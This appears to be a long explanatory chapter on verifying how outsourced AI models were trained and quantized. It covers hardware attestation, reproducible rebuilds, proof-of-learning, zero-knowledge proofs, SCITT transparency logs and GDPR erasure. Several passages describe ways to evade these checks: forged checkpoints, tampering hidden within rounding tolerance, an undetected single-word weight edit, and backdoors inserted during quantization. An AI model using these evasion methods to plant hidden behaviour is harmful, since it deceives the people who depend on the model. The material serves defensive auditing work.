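Suppose the bank pays an outside firm to fine-tune mortgage-v2 with three passes over its customer-service transcripts. The firm makes one pass, keeps the savings, and signs a build attestation that lists three. The signature is valid, and the bank can't reliably tell from the model's answers how many passes the firm made.

The bank can check more than the signature in three ways. It can require the firm to train on a processor that reports which software it loaded. It can repeat the work and compare the results. Or it can ask for evidence that would be very hard to produce without doing the training, such as a mathematical proof of each step.

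### How a processor reports what it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a computation from whoever operates the machine, so the firm's own administrators shouldn't be able to read or change what happens inside. RFC 9334, an internet standards document from 2023, describes how such a machine can convince an outsider. An attester (here the firm's server) produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party (the bank) acts on the result. The bank could run the verifier itself or use the chip manufacturer's service. In this case the steps would be:

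1. The bank sends a random number, so that the firm can't reuse an old report.
2. As the TEE starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The training program runs and hashes the base model, the transcripts, the settings and the finished model.
4. The processor signs a report that covers the measurement, the program's hashes and the random number. Its signing key traces back to the manufacturer.
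5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.

If the approved program always makes three passes, or records how many it made, the firm can't hide the missing two.

A measurement is only a hash, however, so somebody has to read the program's source code, build it, and confirm that it records its inputs correctly. Otherwise the bank learns only that an unknown program ran. If the approved program downloads a training script after it starts, the measurement may not cover that script. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence's reliability depends on the TEE, how current the list of approved values is, and the manufacturer's signing system.

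### Attesting a whole pipeline

Atlas, the Intel system by Spoczynski and colleagues, links many such reports into a history. A pipeline's code runs in a TEE, and a program called an attestation client hashes every file that enters or leaves the pipeline. When a job ends, the client signs a record of it with a key the TEE generated. The record includes the hashes of the records for the job's inputs, so a verifier can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model and dataset. A Merkle-tree log stores all the records, along with known-good hashes of files and software.

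The prototype added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests on two small pipelines. One fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, and the other fine-tuned a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Spoczynski and colleagues planned more extensive benchmarks and named GPU support as an open difficulty, so the result is weak evidence of how much the prototype would slow the training of a large model.

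They assume that the log's operator is trustworthy and that the chips work correctly. They exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through signs such as timing or memory access patterns.

Their most ambitious claim is that the log makes it possible to detect undeclared dependencies and intentional omissions by a model's producer. They assert this in their security analysis but report no test of it, and it seems only partly true. If the fine-tuning job loads a second dataset inside the TEE, the client hashes it, so the firm can't leave it out of the log. If the bank's policy requires an evaluation and the log has no record of one, the verifier will notice.

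But the firm could first train the base model on leaked mortgage files, using an ordinary server, and then load the altered weights into the TEE as its starting point. The client would record the altered model's hash, and the bank would catch this if the original supplier had published the right hash. If the firm had made the base model itself, there would be no independent hash to compare. The firm could also mix undeclared documents into the dataset before the client hashes it. Zhao's argument about logs that the audited party writes alone still holds for everything the firm does outside the TEE.

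### From small models to GPUs

*Laminator* (2024) applied hardware attestation to model documentation. It runs an operation such as training or testing inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and turns the signed measurements into "property cards". A test score on a card comes with a report on the program, model and data used to calculate it, so a reader doesn't have to rely on the developer's claim.

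Laminator keeps the whole computation inside one protected region of an Intel processor. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out that this is impractical for large language models, which need GPUs and use datasets too big for protected memory. Their system pairs an Intel feature that protects a whole virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that can attest to its own configuration. The processor's report includes the GPU's. The dataset stays on an ordinary disk, and the system hashes each record as it reads it, then combines the hashes much as Sentry's lattice hash does.

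PAL\*M added less than 11% to the time of common operations. That figure may not include the slowdown from protected mode itself, since PAL\*M's stated goal is low overhead compared with the same machine already running in that mode. For newer GPUs, the slowdown from protected mode depends heavily on the software. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that the GPU's own calculations ran at almost full speed, but that moving data between processor and GPU became a bottleneck. The same model-serving software lost about 10% of its performance on one NVIDIA GPU and about 26% on a much faster one. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, put the loss at 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard settings. Both sets of figures are for answering requests. Training on many GPUs would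 also involve encrypted traffic between them.

Many data centres still have GPUs without a protected mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that such a GPU do the heavy calculations while a TEE on the CPU holds the model and recomputes a random part of the GPU's work. This combines hardware attestation with repetition, but it fails if the firm tampers with work that the TEE does not recompute.

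### Production use and physical attacks

The best-known production system is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too large for an iPhone to process itself. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a transparency log, and the phone sends data only to a server whose attested measurement appears in the log. Outside researchers can inspect the published software. Users still have to trust Apple as the maker of the chips, and the system covers answers to requests, not the training of the models.

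According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both rent out protected machines, but their main services for querying AI models, Vertex AI and Bedrock, don't give customers attested answers.

In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to tap the connection between its processor and its memory. Some of the teams recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a training run that never took place in a TEE.

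Physical attacks matter more for audits than for most other uses of TEEs. A bank that rents a cloud server mainly worries about other tenants and remote intruders, but when it audits a training firm, the firm it suspects may own the building that houses the machines. Atlas and PAL\*M both treat physical attacks as out of scope, so neither should satisfy a customer who thinks the firm might open the machine. The bank could insist that the firm train in an independent data centre, but it would then be relying on guards and inspections as well as cryptography.

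### Rebuilding a quantized model

Repeating the work removes the need to trust a chip. Quantization is a good place to start because it takes far less computing than training. Anyone with the original weights, the quantization program and its settings can run the program again and compare the hash of the result with that of the published file. Software developers already do this for ordinary programs. In continuous tests, over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, were identical when built twice.

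Liu and Tsai examined whether the same could work for models. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in GGUF, a format for running quantized models on personal computers, and excluded two that had no model file. None of the remaining 198 recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild its model bit for bit. For 148, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and only a record of the software version and the environment in which it ran was missing. The format has no field for this. Nineteen of the 198 model cards, 18 of them from two publishers, named the software release, but none gave the compiler or its relevant settings.

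A missing record doesn't make rebuilding impossible, so Liu and Tsai tried it on eight files from four repositories. With only the published information, they reproduced one. They then supplied two settings that the model cards omitted:

- The precision of each part of the model. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests about four bits per weight, but the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision.
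- Whether the compiler had merged certain multiplications and additions into single operations.

With both settings, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, and five matched on arm64, the family in phones and recent Macs. The file that failed on both came from an older release, whose compiled code depended on the processor of the computer that compiled it. The other two arm64 failures were each caused by a mismatch in one part of the model, where the two processor families store zeros as different codes with the same numerical value.

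Some publishers also use a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and got slightly different numbers. When they quantized the model with their version instead of the publisher's, 141 of its 335 parts changed. The publisher therefore has to supply the exact file.

### Why honest rebuilds differ

Computers store most numbers in AI models in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The result of a calculation can depend on when the rounding happens. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds it to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it merges the two operations and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088.

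Real models use more digits, so the differences are much smaller. But a quantizer tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales have almost the same error, a tiny difference can change which one it keeps, and the program then writes different bytes.

GPUs are another source of variation because they split long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can differ between GPUs. If a computer keeps only four digits, adding 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 1000, since it rounds 1000.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1001. Two training runs done honestly on different GPUs can therefore diverge.

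Differences between honest rebuilds can hide cheating because the checker has to allow for them. If all honest rebuilds produced the same bytes, any mismatch would show that something was done differently. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, someone could make small, evenly scattered changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, about two million, without exceeding the variation between honest rebuilds.

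A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. Researchers slightly adjusted the numbers that represent a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests detected the change.

In one experiment, telling the compiler not to merge operations removed the differences between the two processor families for all four file types. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, which is within the margin of error. But as of September 2026, this compiler setting wasn't the default in llama.cpp, the program that most GGUF publishers use. It also doesn't remove every difference, as the stored zeros show.

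### Why signing the quantized file isn't enough

A publisher's signature on a quantized model shows who published it but doesn't tie it to the original weights. Suppose a volunteer downloads the supplier's signed base model, quantizes it, adds a backdoor and signs the result. The supplier's signature is valid for the original and the volunteer's is valid for the altered copy, but neither shows whether the copy is a faithful quantization of the original.

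Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of everything used to do so, including the hash of the original weights, the precision settings, the calibration file and the software environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish their signed results in a transparency log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to rebuild the model themselves.

If the original weights contain a hidden fault, a faithful rebuild will reproduce it. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes them. Rebuilding also requires the original weights, so outsiders can't do it when a developer keeps them secret. Repeating all of pretraining would take about as much computation as the original run, so researchers have looked for ways to check training with less.

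### Proof-of-learning and how it broke

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, along with the settings and a list of the data used between checkpoints. The verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint, and measures how far the result is from the later one. Rounding can make the results differ slightly, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance. They hoped that faking a convincing series of checkpoints would take at least as much work as training the model.

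In 2022, another team showed that this was wrong by working backwards from a finished model. They invented checkpoints and slightly altered data points so that training on them would appear to lead from one checkpoint to the next. This took much less computing than real training. A 2023 paper co-written by Jia described attacks that needed even less computing and also worked against the original software. It concluded that nobody could prove a check of this kind secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

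A dishonest trainer could exploit the distance that the verifier allows between its own result and the trainer's checkpoint. The verifier repeats each interval from a checkpoint that the trainer supplied, so it doesn't detect deviations that build up across intervals. If it accepts a distance of 0.5, the trainer could push the model 0.4 in the same chosen direction in each of 100 intervals. Every interval would pass, but the model could end up 40 units from where honest training would have taken it.

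Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a different approach in 2023, called proof-of-training-data. A language model briefly does better on text it has just seen, so a verifier who has the checkpoints and the data can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the right batch. The test takes little compute, but it is better at showing that the model saw the declared data than that it saw nothing else. Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that a trainer can use all the declared data and add some poisoned examples.

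### Newer ways to spot-check training

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, address the problem of tolerance by comparing gradients instead of weights. A gradient is the set of adjustments to the weights computed from a batch of data. Before the job starts, somebody runs the same training on different GPUs and records how much the gradients vary. The training firm then does the work and publishes hashes of its checkpoints. After that, a random draw decides which intervals a committee will repeat, and the firm loses a deposit if the gradients differ too much.

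OVIG withstood every attack tested, including skipping data, training at lower precision, and steering the model while staying within the permitted variation. Three older methods, including proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data, each failed at least once. OVIG required 14.3% more computation, not counting the runs that set the tolerance. With training settings held fixed, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals.

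To use OVIG, the bank would have to trust that most of the committee is honest and let its members see the data for the intervals they repeat, which would be difficult with customer transcripts. OVIG does not cover tampering with the optimizer's stored state (the running averages that shape each update). It is also new and may have weaknesses that haven't been found yet, as proof-of-learning did when it first looked secure.

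In Liu and Sharma's scheme, a "witness" is a certificate from the training run, not an independent party that countersigns a log. A program that runs alongside the training job writes a signed record for each update, containing a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the update. The program also repeats a random sample of updates to check them. Someone who later suspects that a particular text was in the training data, or left out of it, can query the records. For a model with two billion parameters, the scheme increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

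The fast version of Liu and Sharma's method relies on a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machine. They assume that the trainer can't forge or alter the program's behaviour, even though their paper's subtitle describes trust in the training "without trusting the trainer". Cryptographers broke an early scheme for hiding keys in scrambled software within a few years, so this assumption needs testing by determined attackers. A TEE or a zero-knowledge proof could replace the scrambled program, though either would have drawbacks.

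Random checks work well against a firm that cuts corners throughout and badly against one that cheats rarely. If the verifier repeats each update with probability *p*, and *k* updates are false, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 1% of updates checked, a firm that falsifies 300 has about a 5% chance of going undetected, while a firm that falsifies one has a 99% chance. Skipping two of three passes would affect thousands of updates in a long run, so the bank would almost certainly notice, but it might miss a brief poisoning attack.

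### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers in it. The firm first publishes commitments to the dataset and the starting weights. Like a hash, a commitment fixes the data so that the firm can't change them later. The firm then produces a proof that the stated training procedure, applied to those data, gives the committed final weights. The bank can check the proof without seeing the weights or the data.

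Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which means computing enormous numbers of sums. Many systems check these with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the firm claims that the four values of f(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1, where x and y are each 0 or 1, add up to 11:

1. The firm adds up over y only and sends g(x) = 7x + 2. The bank checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The bank picks a random value for x, say 5, and computes g(5) = 37.
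3. The firm sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 15y + 11. The bank checks that h(0) + h(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
4. The bank picks a random value for y, say 4, and computes h(4) = 71. It then checks that f(5, 4) is also 71.

If the firm had claimed 12, it would have needed a false g to pass the first check. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so the false g would almost certainly give the wrong value at the bank's random x. Real systems choose x from a vast range of numbers, so the chance of missing a false g is negligible. In the last step, the bank gets the value of f from the firm's commitments, with a proof that the value is correct, so the firm doesn't have to reveal f. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

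Making the proof is the most demanding step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the proof has to cover every intermediate value, using whole-number arithmetic that GPUs weren't built for. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model involves about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because the software handles the model one layer at a time.

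The models whose training can be proved have become much larger within a few years. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved the training of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with close to an hour of preparation and under ten minutes for the final stage. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) did the same for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Each training step took 15 minutes to prove, and the proof took 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps it covered.

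Current systems handle language models by limiting the proof to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the calculation of the model's output, the gradients and the update. According to Xia and colleagues, proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as running it. At the upper end, 1,000 steps would take around four minutes to run and nearly three days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues could not find the model size for that result.

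Checking a proof can also be slow. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves, verification took 14–31% as long as making the proof. Nobody appears to have produced a proof for the pretraining of a large language model. If proving took a thousand times as long as training, a three-month run would take about 250 years to prove on the same machines.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the training out, although it calls its method a "proof of training". The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to them. Going by separate benchmarks of the main operations, the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.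 This method would suit a bank that cares about a model's performance, but it wouldn't show whether the firm made three passes or which data it used.

### What correct training leaves open

Even with a perfect proof of training, the firm could train with many seeds and prove only the run that gave the result it wanted. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) show in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a trainer can bias a model this way while following the procedure exactly. They propose proving instead that the model is close to the best possible one, but this works only for simpler models whose best solution is mathematically well defined. For neural networks, the bank could choose the seed after the firm has committed to the data. The same rule would help with hardware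 attestation and repetition, which have the same gap.

None of these methods shows that the data were lawful or that the model is safe. If the bank had no right to use its customers' transcripts, the hashes would still match and every proof would pass. The checks would also pass if the data were poisoned but processed correctly, and the resulting model would be poisoned too. Some systems can help with narrower questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and model and auditors can later request calculations on them without seeing either. An auditor could use it to search the training data for a particular novel, but a court would still have to decide whether the developer was allowed to train on it.

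For the bank's outsourced job, random repetition seems the most practical choice if the checkers may see the transcripts, and a TEE in an independent data centre seems best if they may not. Quantized files are worth rebuilding in full, since this takes little compute and the results can be compared exactly. Zero-knowledge proofs suit short fine-tuning runs where neither side trusts any hardware and someone is willing to pay for the long proving time.

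| | Hardware attestation | Re-derivation | Evidence of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | An inspected program, its inputs and a processor with a TEE | The original inputs, all settings and the software environment | Checkpoints and data for spot checks, or commitments for a zero-knowledge proof |
| What comes out | A signed report on the program and the hashes it recorded | A match or a mismatch | A pass or fail on sampled steps, or a proof that covers every step |
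| What the bank must trust | The chip's maker, the physical security of the machine and whoever inspected the program | Its own rebuild or independent rebuilders | For spot checks, the checkers and an unpredictable sample; for proofs, the cryptography and software |
| Extra cost | Under 8% and under 11% in two prototypes | One repetition of the work | About 14–19% for recent spot checks; about 1,000 times the step for a LoRA proof |
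| How it fails | Stolen keys, side channels, or work done outside the TEE | Missing settings, or rounding differences that hide tampering | Rare cheating between spot checks, or a model too large to prove |

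## Sharing records between organizations while protecting secrets and personal data

To rebuild a quantized model or check a training run, the bank needs records that other firms keep, and those firms have reasons not to share them. A base-model developer's log lists its data sources, filtering rules and failed experiments, which could save a competitor months of work. The developer's contracts with data suppliers may forbid disclosing their terms, and the log may contain staff names and users' messages. Ojewale and colleagues expect trade secrets, contracts and privacy to keep many raw logs confidential. Liability is another reason not to share logs, since a customer who sues could use a logged waiver or failed test as evidence.

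The bank can manage with much less than the full log. At a minimum, it needs to know:

- the hash of the exact model it received
- which tests the supplier ran on that version, and what they covered
- whether the supplier has since changed the model or found a defect
- who signed each of these claims, and where an auditor can find the log entry behind it

### Signed pointers and summaries

Ojewale and colleagues propose that a firm keep its log private and publish signed pointers to particular entries. A pointer gives the log's address and the labels of the log and the entry, along with a few fields that reveal nothing sensitive. For the base model behind BankGPT, it might look like this:

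```
LOG        supplier's development log, held by the supplier
ENTRY      evt-20871 (evaluation)
MODEL      sha256: 4e07...
SUMMARY    tested on consumer-finance questions before release
SIGNER     the supplier
```

The bank can confirm that the pointer refers to the model it received. If a customer complains, an auditor with access rights can go straight to entry 20871 and read the full results.

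The example fields in the proposal include hashes of artifacts, such as the model files, but not of the log entry itself. The supplier could therefore rewrite the entry after the complaint, and the pointer would still lead to it. Adding the entry's hash would make such a change detectable. Because the pointer is useless if the entry is deleted, the bank also needs a contract that obliges the supplier to keep the entry and open it to auditors.

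### SCITT: a standard way to register statements

Firms that exchange signed statements also need a common way to log them. In June 2026 the IETF published one as RFC 9943, which Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, call SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Unlike Sharif's draft, it has the consensus of the IETF community. It generalizes Certificate Transparency to statements about any product, although its examples come from ordinary software. For a base model, the steps would be:

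1. The supplier, called the issuer, writes a statement about the model. It adds an identifier for itself and one for the model, and signs the result.
2. It sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which runs a transparency log.
3. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key belongs to an issuer it recognizes. It then applies its registration policy, which might require that test reports name the test version.
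4. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log.
5. The supplier attaches the receipt to the statement and sends both to the bank, which can check them without contacting the service.

The service must log its registration policy and apply the latest version. An auditor can then repeat the checks that applied when the supplier registered its statement, even if the service has since changed its rules.

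The service can log statements without interpreting their contents. A statement can be a build attestation, a bill of materials or a release approval, and the issuer can encrypt it or register only its hash. For example, the supplier could register the hash of a confidential test report in March and show the report to the bank's auditor in June. The auditor could then check the report against the hash to confirm that it was the March version.

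Some information still leaks. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares the log with related databases might work out the order in which a firm built, signed and uploaded its products. A competitor might learn from this that a release is near. An issuer that submits full statements to the service also has to trust it to keep them confidential.

### What SCITT leaves unsolved

A receipt proves that an issuer made a statement, not that it is true. If the supplier discovers an error in its March report, it can register a corrected one in May under the same identifiers. But the March receipt will still pass every check, and the standard doesn't specify how the bank would learn of the correction. The bank would have to keep searching the log for newer statements about its model.

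Issuers can also refuse to take part, or register only the statements that suit them. Birkholz and colleagues advise customers not to accept a signed statement unless they can find a receipt from a service they trust. This makes it harder for a supplier to show a statement to one customer and hide it from everyone else, but the supplier could still run ten tests and register only the nine it passed. A registration policy could require suppliers to register their test plans in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that missing results would be noticeable.

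Stolen keys are a harder problem. The standard calls for issuers and services to announce a theft clearly but doesn't specify how to revoke keys. If someone steals the key a service uses to sign receipts, the service can roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. Issuers who registered honest statements after that point would presumably have to register them again. A dishonest operator could also falsely claim a theft to remove an unwelcome statement, though witnesses and issuers who kept the old receipts could show that it had been removed.

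The order of log entries can also mislead readers, because issuers sign statements before registering them. A statement's position doesn't show when the issuer signed it unless the service's policy guarantees that it does.

### Why a plain hash can reveal a secret

Registering only a hash hides a long report well but can fail to hide short or predictable data. Suppose the bank wants to record who approved the March rollout without revealing the name to outsiders, so it publishes the SHA-256 hash of the chair's staff number, 1234. The hash begins 03ac6742. Staff numbers have four digits, so anyone with a laptop can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match in a fraction of a second. Dates of birth, pass-or-fail results and scores out of 100 are just as easy to guess.

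The solution is to add a salt, a long random number that the bank keeps secret:

c = SHA-256(1234 ‖ salt)

If the bank adds a salt of 256 random bits before hashing, an outsider who guesses 1234 can't test the guess. To prove later who approved the rollout, the bank reveals the staff number and the salt, and an auditor recomputes the hash. The bank can't claim that employee 5678 approved it, because it would have to find another salt that gives the same hash with that number. The published hash is therefore a commitment, like those used in zero-knowledge proofs.

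The bank should use a new salt for every entry. If it reused one, all the chair's approvals would have the same hash, and readers could tell that one person had made them. The bank must also keep the salts out of the log, since publishing them would let outsiders test all 10,000 numbers again.

### Showing only part of a record

Salted commitments also let a firm reveal some fields of a signed record and hide the rest, which is called selective disclosure. The supplier could commit separately to the date, score, test provider and dataset names in its test report, each with its own salt, and sign the list of commitments. It could then give the bank the date and score with their salts. The bank would check those two against the signed list and learn nothing about the datasets.

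The bank can see that two fields remain hidden, but it cannot tell whether the supplier left out an unfavourable result before signing. A fixed list of required fields would make it harder to leave one out.

Some records are too sensitive or too complicated to release in pieces. The supplier can instead show the complete record to an auditor who has promised confidentiality, and the auditor can sign a summary for customers. Customers would have to trust the auditor's judgement, and an auditor chosen and paid by the supplier may be reluctant to criticize it.

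### The right to erasure

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organization to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as when the law requires the organization to keep it. Suppose the customer whose complaint is entry 10 in BankGPT's log asks the bank to erase her details, and no exception applies. If the entry contains her name, removing it makes the log inconsistent with the hashes the bank has sent to auditors or witnesses.

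The most relevant official advice is *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The EDPB published a draft in 2025 and the final version on 7 July 2026. The guidelines apply only partly to a blockchain that one organization runs for itself, and only by analogy to other kinds of log, but any append-only record raises the same difficulty.

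The EDPB doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse. An organization must plan for erasure when it designs the system, and if it hasn't, it may have to delete the whole blockchain. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejected the view that a blockchain's immutability overrides the GDPR. It also declined to endorse particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

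The bank has three main options:

| Method | What remains in the log | How the bank erases the data | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep personal data outside the log | A random reference number | It deletes the outside record | Someone keeps a copy, or other details in the log identify the customer |
| Encrypt the data and destroy the key | Unreadable text | It deletes every copy of the customer's key | A copy of the key survives, or someone breaks the encryption years later |
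| Store only a commitment | A short value | It deletes the data and the salt | A copy of the salt survives, or the salt was too short |

Keeping the complaint outside the log is the simplest option, but the bank could then alter it without changing the log, unless the log contains a commitment to it. If the bank instead encrypts the complaint and stores it in the log, every monitor that has downloaded the log holds an encrypted copy. The bank then needs a separate key for each customer, so that it can erase one customer's data by deleting the key without losing the others' data.

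The EDPB still counts encrypted data as personal data, along with salted hashes while the salt exists. Its advice on using them is not entirely consistent. In one passage it recommends a keyed hash (one computed with a secret key) as a suitable proof that data existed, but in another it advises against recording personal data in hashed or encrypted form because the data is hard to erase. It is clearer about unsalted hashes, which it generally considers inadequate for a public blockchain.

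It is most favourable to commitments that are perfectly hiding, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. A common design, the Pedersen commitment, combines the secret *v* with a random number *r*. A toy version computes 3ᵛ × 4ʳ, divides by 11 and keeps the remainder. If *v* is 2 and *r* is 3, the result is 4. But every other value of *v* from 0 to 4 can also give 4:

| *v* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
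|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* that gives 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Once the bank deletes *v* and *r*, the remaining 4 fits all five secrets equally well. In practice, the numbers have hundreds of digits, and the bank can't find a second pair that fits unless it solves a problem that is currently infeasible. If someone solves that problem in 20 years, the secret will still be safe, but the bank could claim to have committed to a different value. No commitment can both hide a value perfectly and make it impossible to change, so a firm that needs lasting evidence should timestamp the commitment again as methods improve.

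Staff also have data protection rights. The EDPB says that a public key is personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person, and that retention limits then apply to whatever the person signed with it. The bank can't leave names out altogether, because an audit trail exists partly to show who approved what. It can use a random staff code in the log, keep the list matching codes to names elsewhere, and delete a name when it no longer has a valid reason to keep it, after which nobody can use the log to hold that person to account.

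Erasure could also become a pretext for destroying evidence. If BankGPT's advice to the customer was bad, the bank would benefit from deleting the conversation. The bank should log each erasure, including the legal ground and who authorized it, but not the erased details.

### The New York Times and OpenAI's deleted chats

A court can order a firm to keep data it has promised to delete, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI says it removes deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted those conversations as evidence. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise delete, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

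According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most business use of OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also unaffected because OpenAI never stored their requests and answers.

OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and broke its privacy commitments. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to lift it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that, in his reasoning, the court could infer that some users wanted to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the deleted chats could differ from those users kept, and the remaining logs would be misleading.

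The parties agreed in August to examine a sample of the chats marked for deletion, and in October they settled the dispute over preservation. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) made their agreement official. OpenAI could resume normal deletion of chats marked from 26 September. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), it had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue preserving the output of certain accounts.

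The publishers also asked for 120 million ordinary conversation logs, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It then proposed to hand over only the conversations in that sample that a keyword search linked to the publishers' work. In January 2026, Stein upheld an order to produce the whole sample (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). He considered users' privacy interests sincere but thought three safeguards protected them: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the logs.

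The publishers asked for sanctions in July, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding tools that could search them. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denied in August that it had violated a preservation order.

The case concerned inference logs, but a court could also order a firm to preserve its development records. The bank would then have to keep keys and salts as well as files, because deleting a customer's key destroys the evidence just as deleting her conversation would. It should tell customers in advance that a legal order can delay deletion.

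Storing nothing, as in OpenAI's zero-retention service, avoids the conflict but would leave BankGPT's investigators without the conversation they need. Stein's safeguards are a reasonable model for audits of sensitive logs. An auditor can work with a random sample of records without names, but the firm under audit shouldn't choose them.

### Who should run a shared log

Each firm could keep its own log and exchange pointers, but customers would then have to find and check many logs. With a shared log, somebody has to operate it:

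| Operator | Main attraction | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A large supplier or cloud provider | It can start quickly and already has the equipment | Competitors must trust it with their release records |
| A consortium of firms | Members share the cost and can watch each other | Members may agree on weak rules or keep outsiders from reading the log |
| A neutral body, such as a non-profit | It has no product of its own to protect | It needs income for decades, and large donors may gain influence |
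| A government agency | It may have the power to make firms take part | Firms may fear leaks or political use, and foreign customers may not trust it |

The EDPB wants organizations to prefer permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who can read and write, because this makes it clearer who is responsible for personal data. For some public blockchains, it strongly encourages the operators to form a consortium or other legal entity that takes on this responsibility. A shared AI log would also need to make clear who is responsible. If five firms ran it without such an entity, a customer who wanted her data erased might have to approach all five.

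SCITT doesn't require one central operator. The same statement can go to several services, each with its own registration policy, and the customer decides which to trust. A bank might accept receipts from a service run by its industry, and a hospital might rely on one supervised by a health regulator. Even a log run by a supplier could be acceptable for hashes and short summaries if it has independent witnesses.

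Computing costs should be low if the log stores only hashes, but staff, security and audits over many years would probably cost more. A fee per entry would discourage firms from registering bad news, so a flat annual fee seems better. Large customers could contribute too because they benefit from the records. Volunteers who publish open models would need free access because they can't be expected to pay much.

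Upstream developers have some reasons to join. One registered test report can save a supplier from answering the same questions for every customer. Birkholz and colleagues add that reputable issuers will check their statements more carefully if anyone with access to the log can review everything they have registered. But this pressure weakens when issuers protect secrets by registering only hashes, because even if the cryptography works perfectly, readers can't review the statements themselves.

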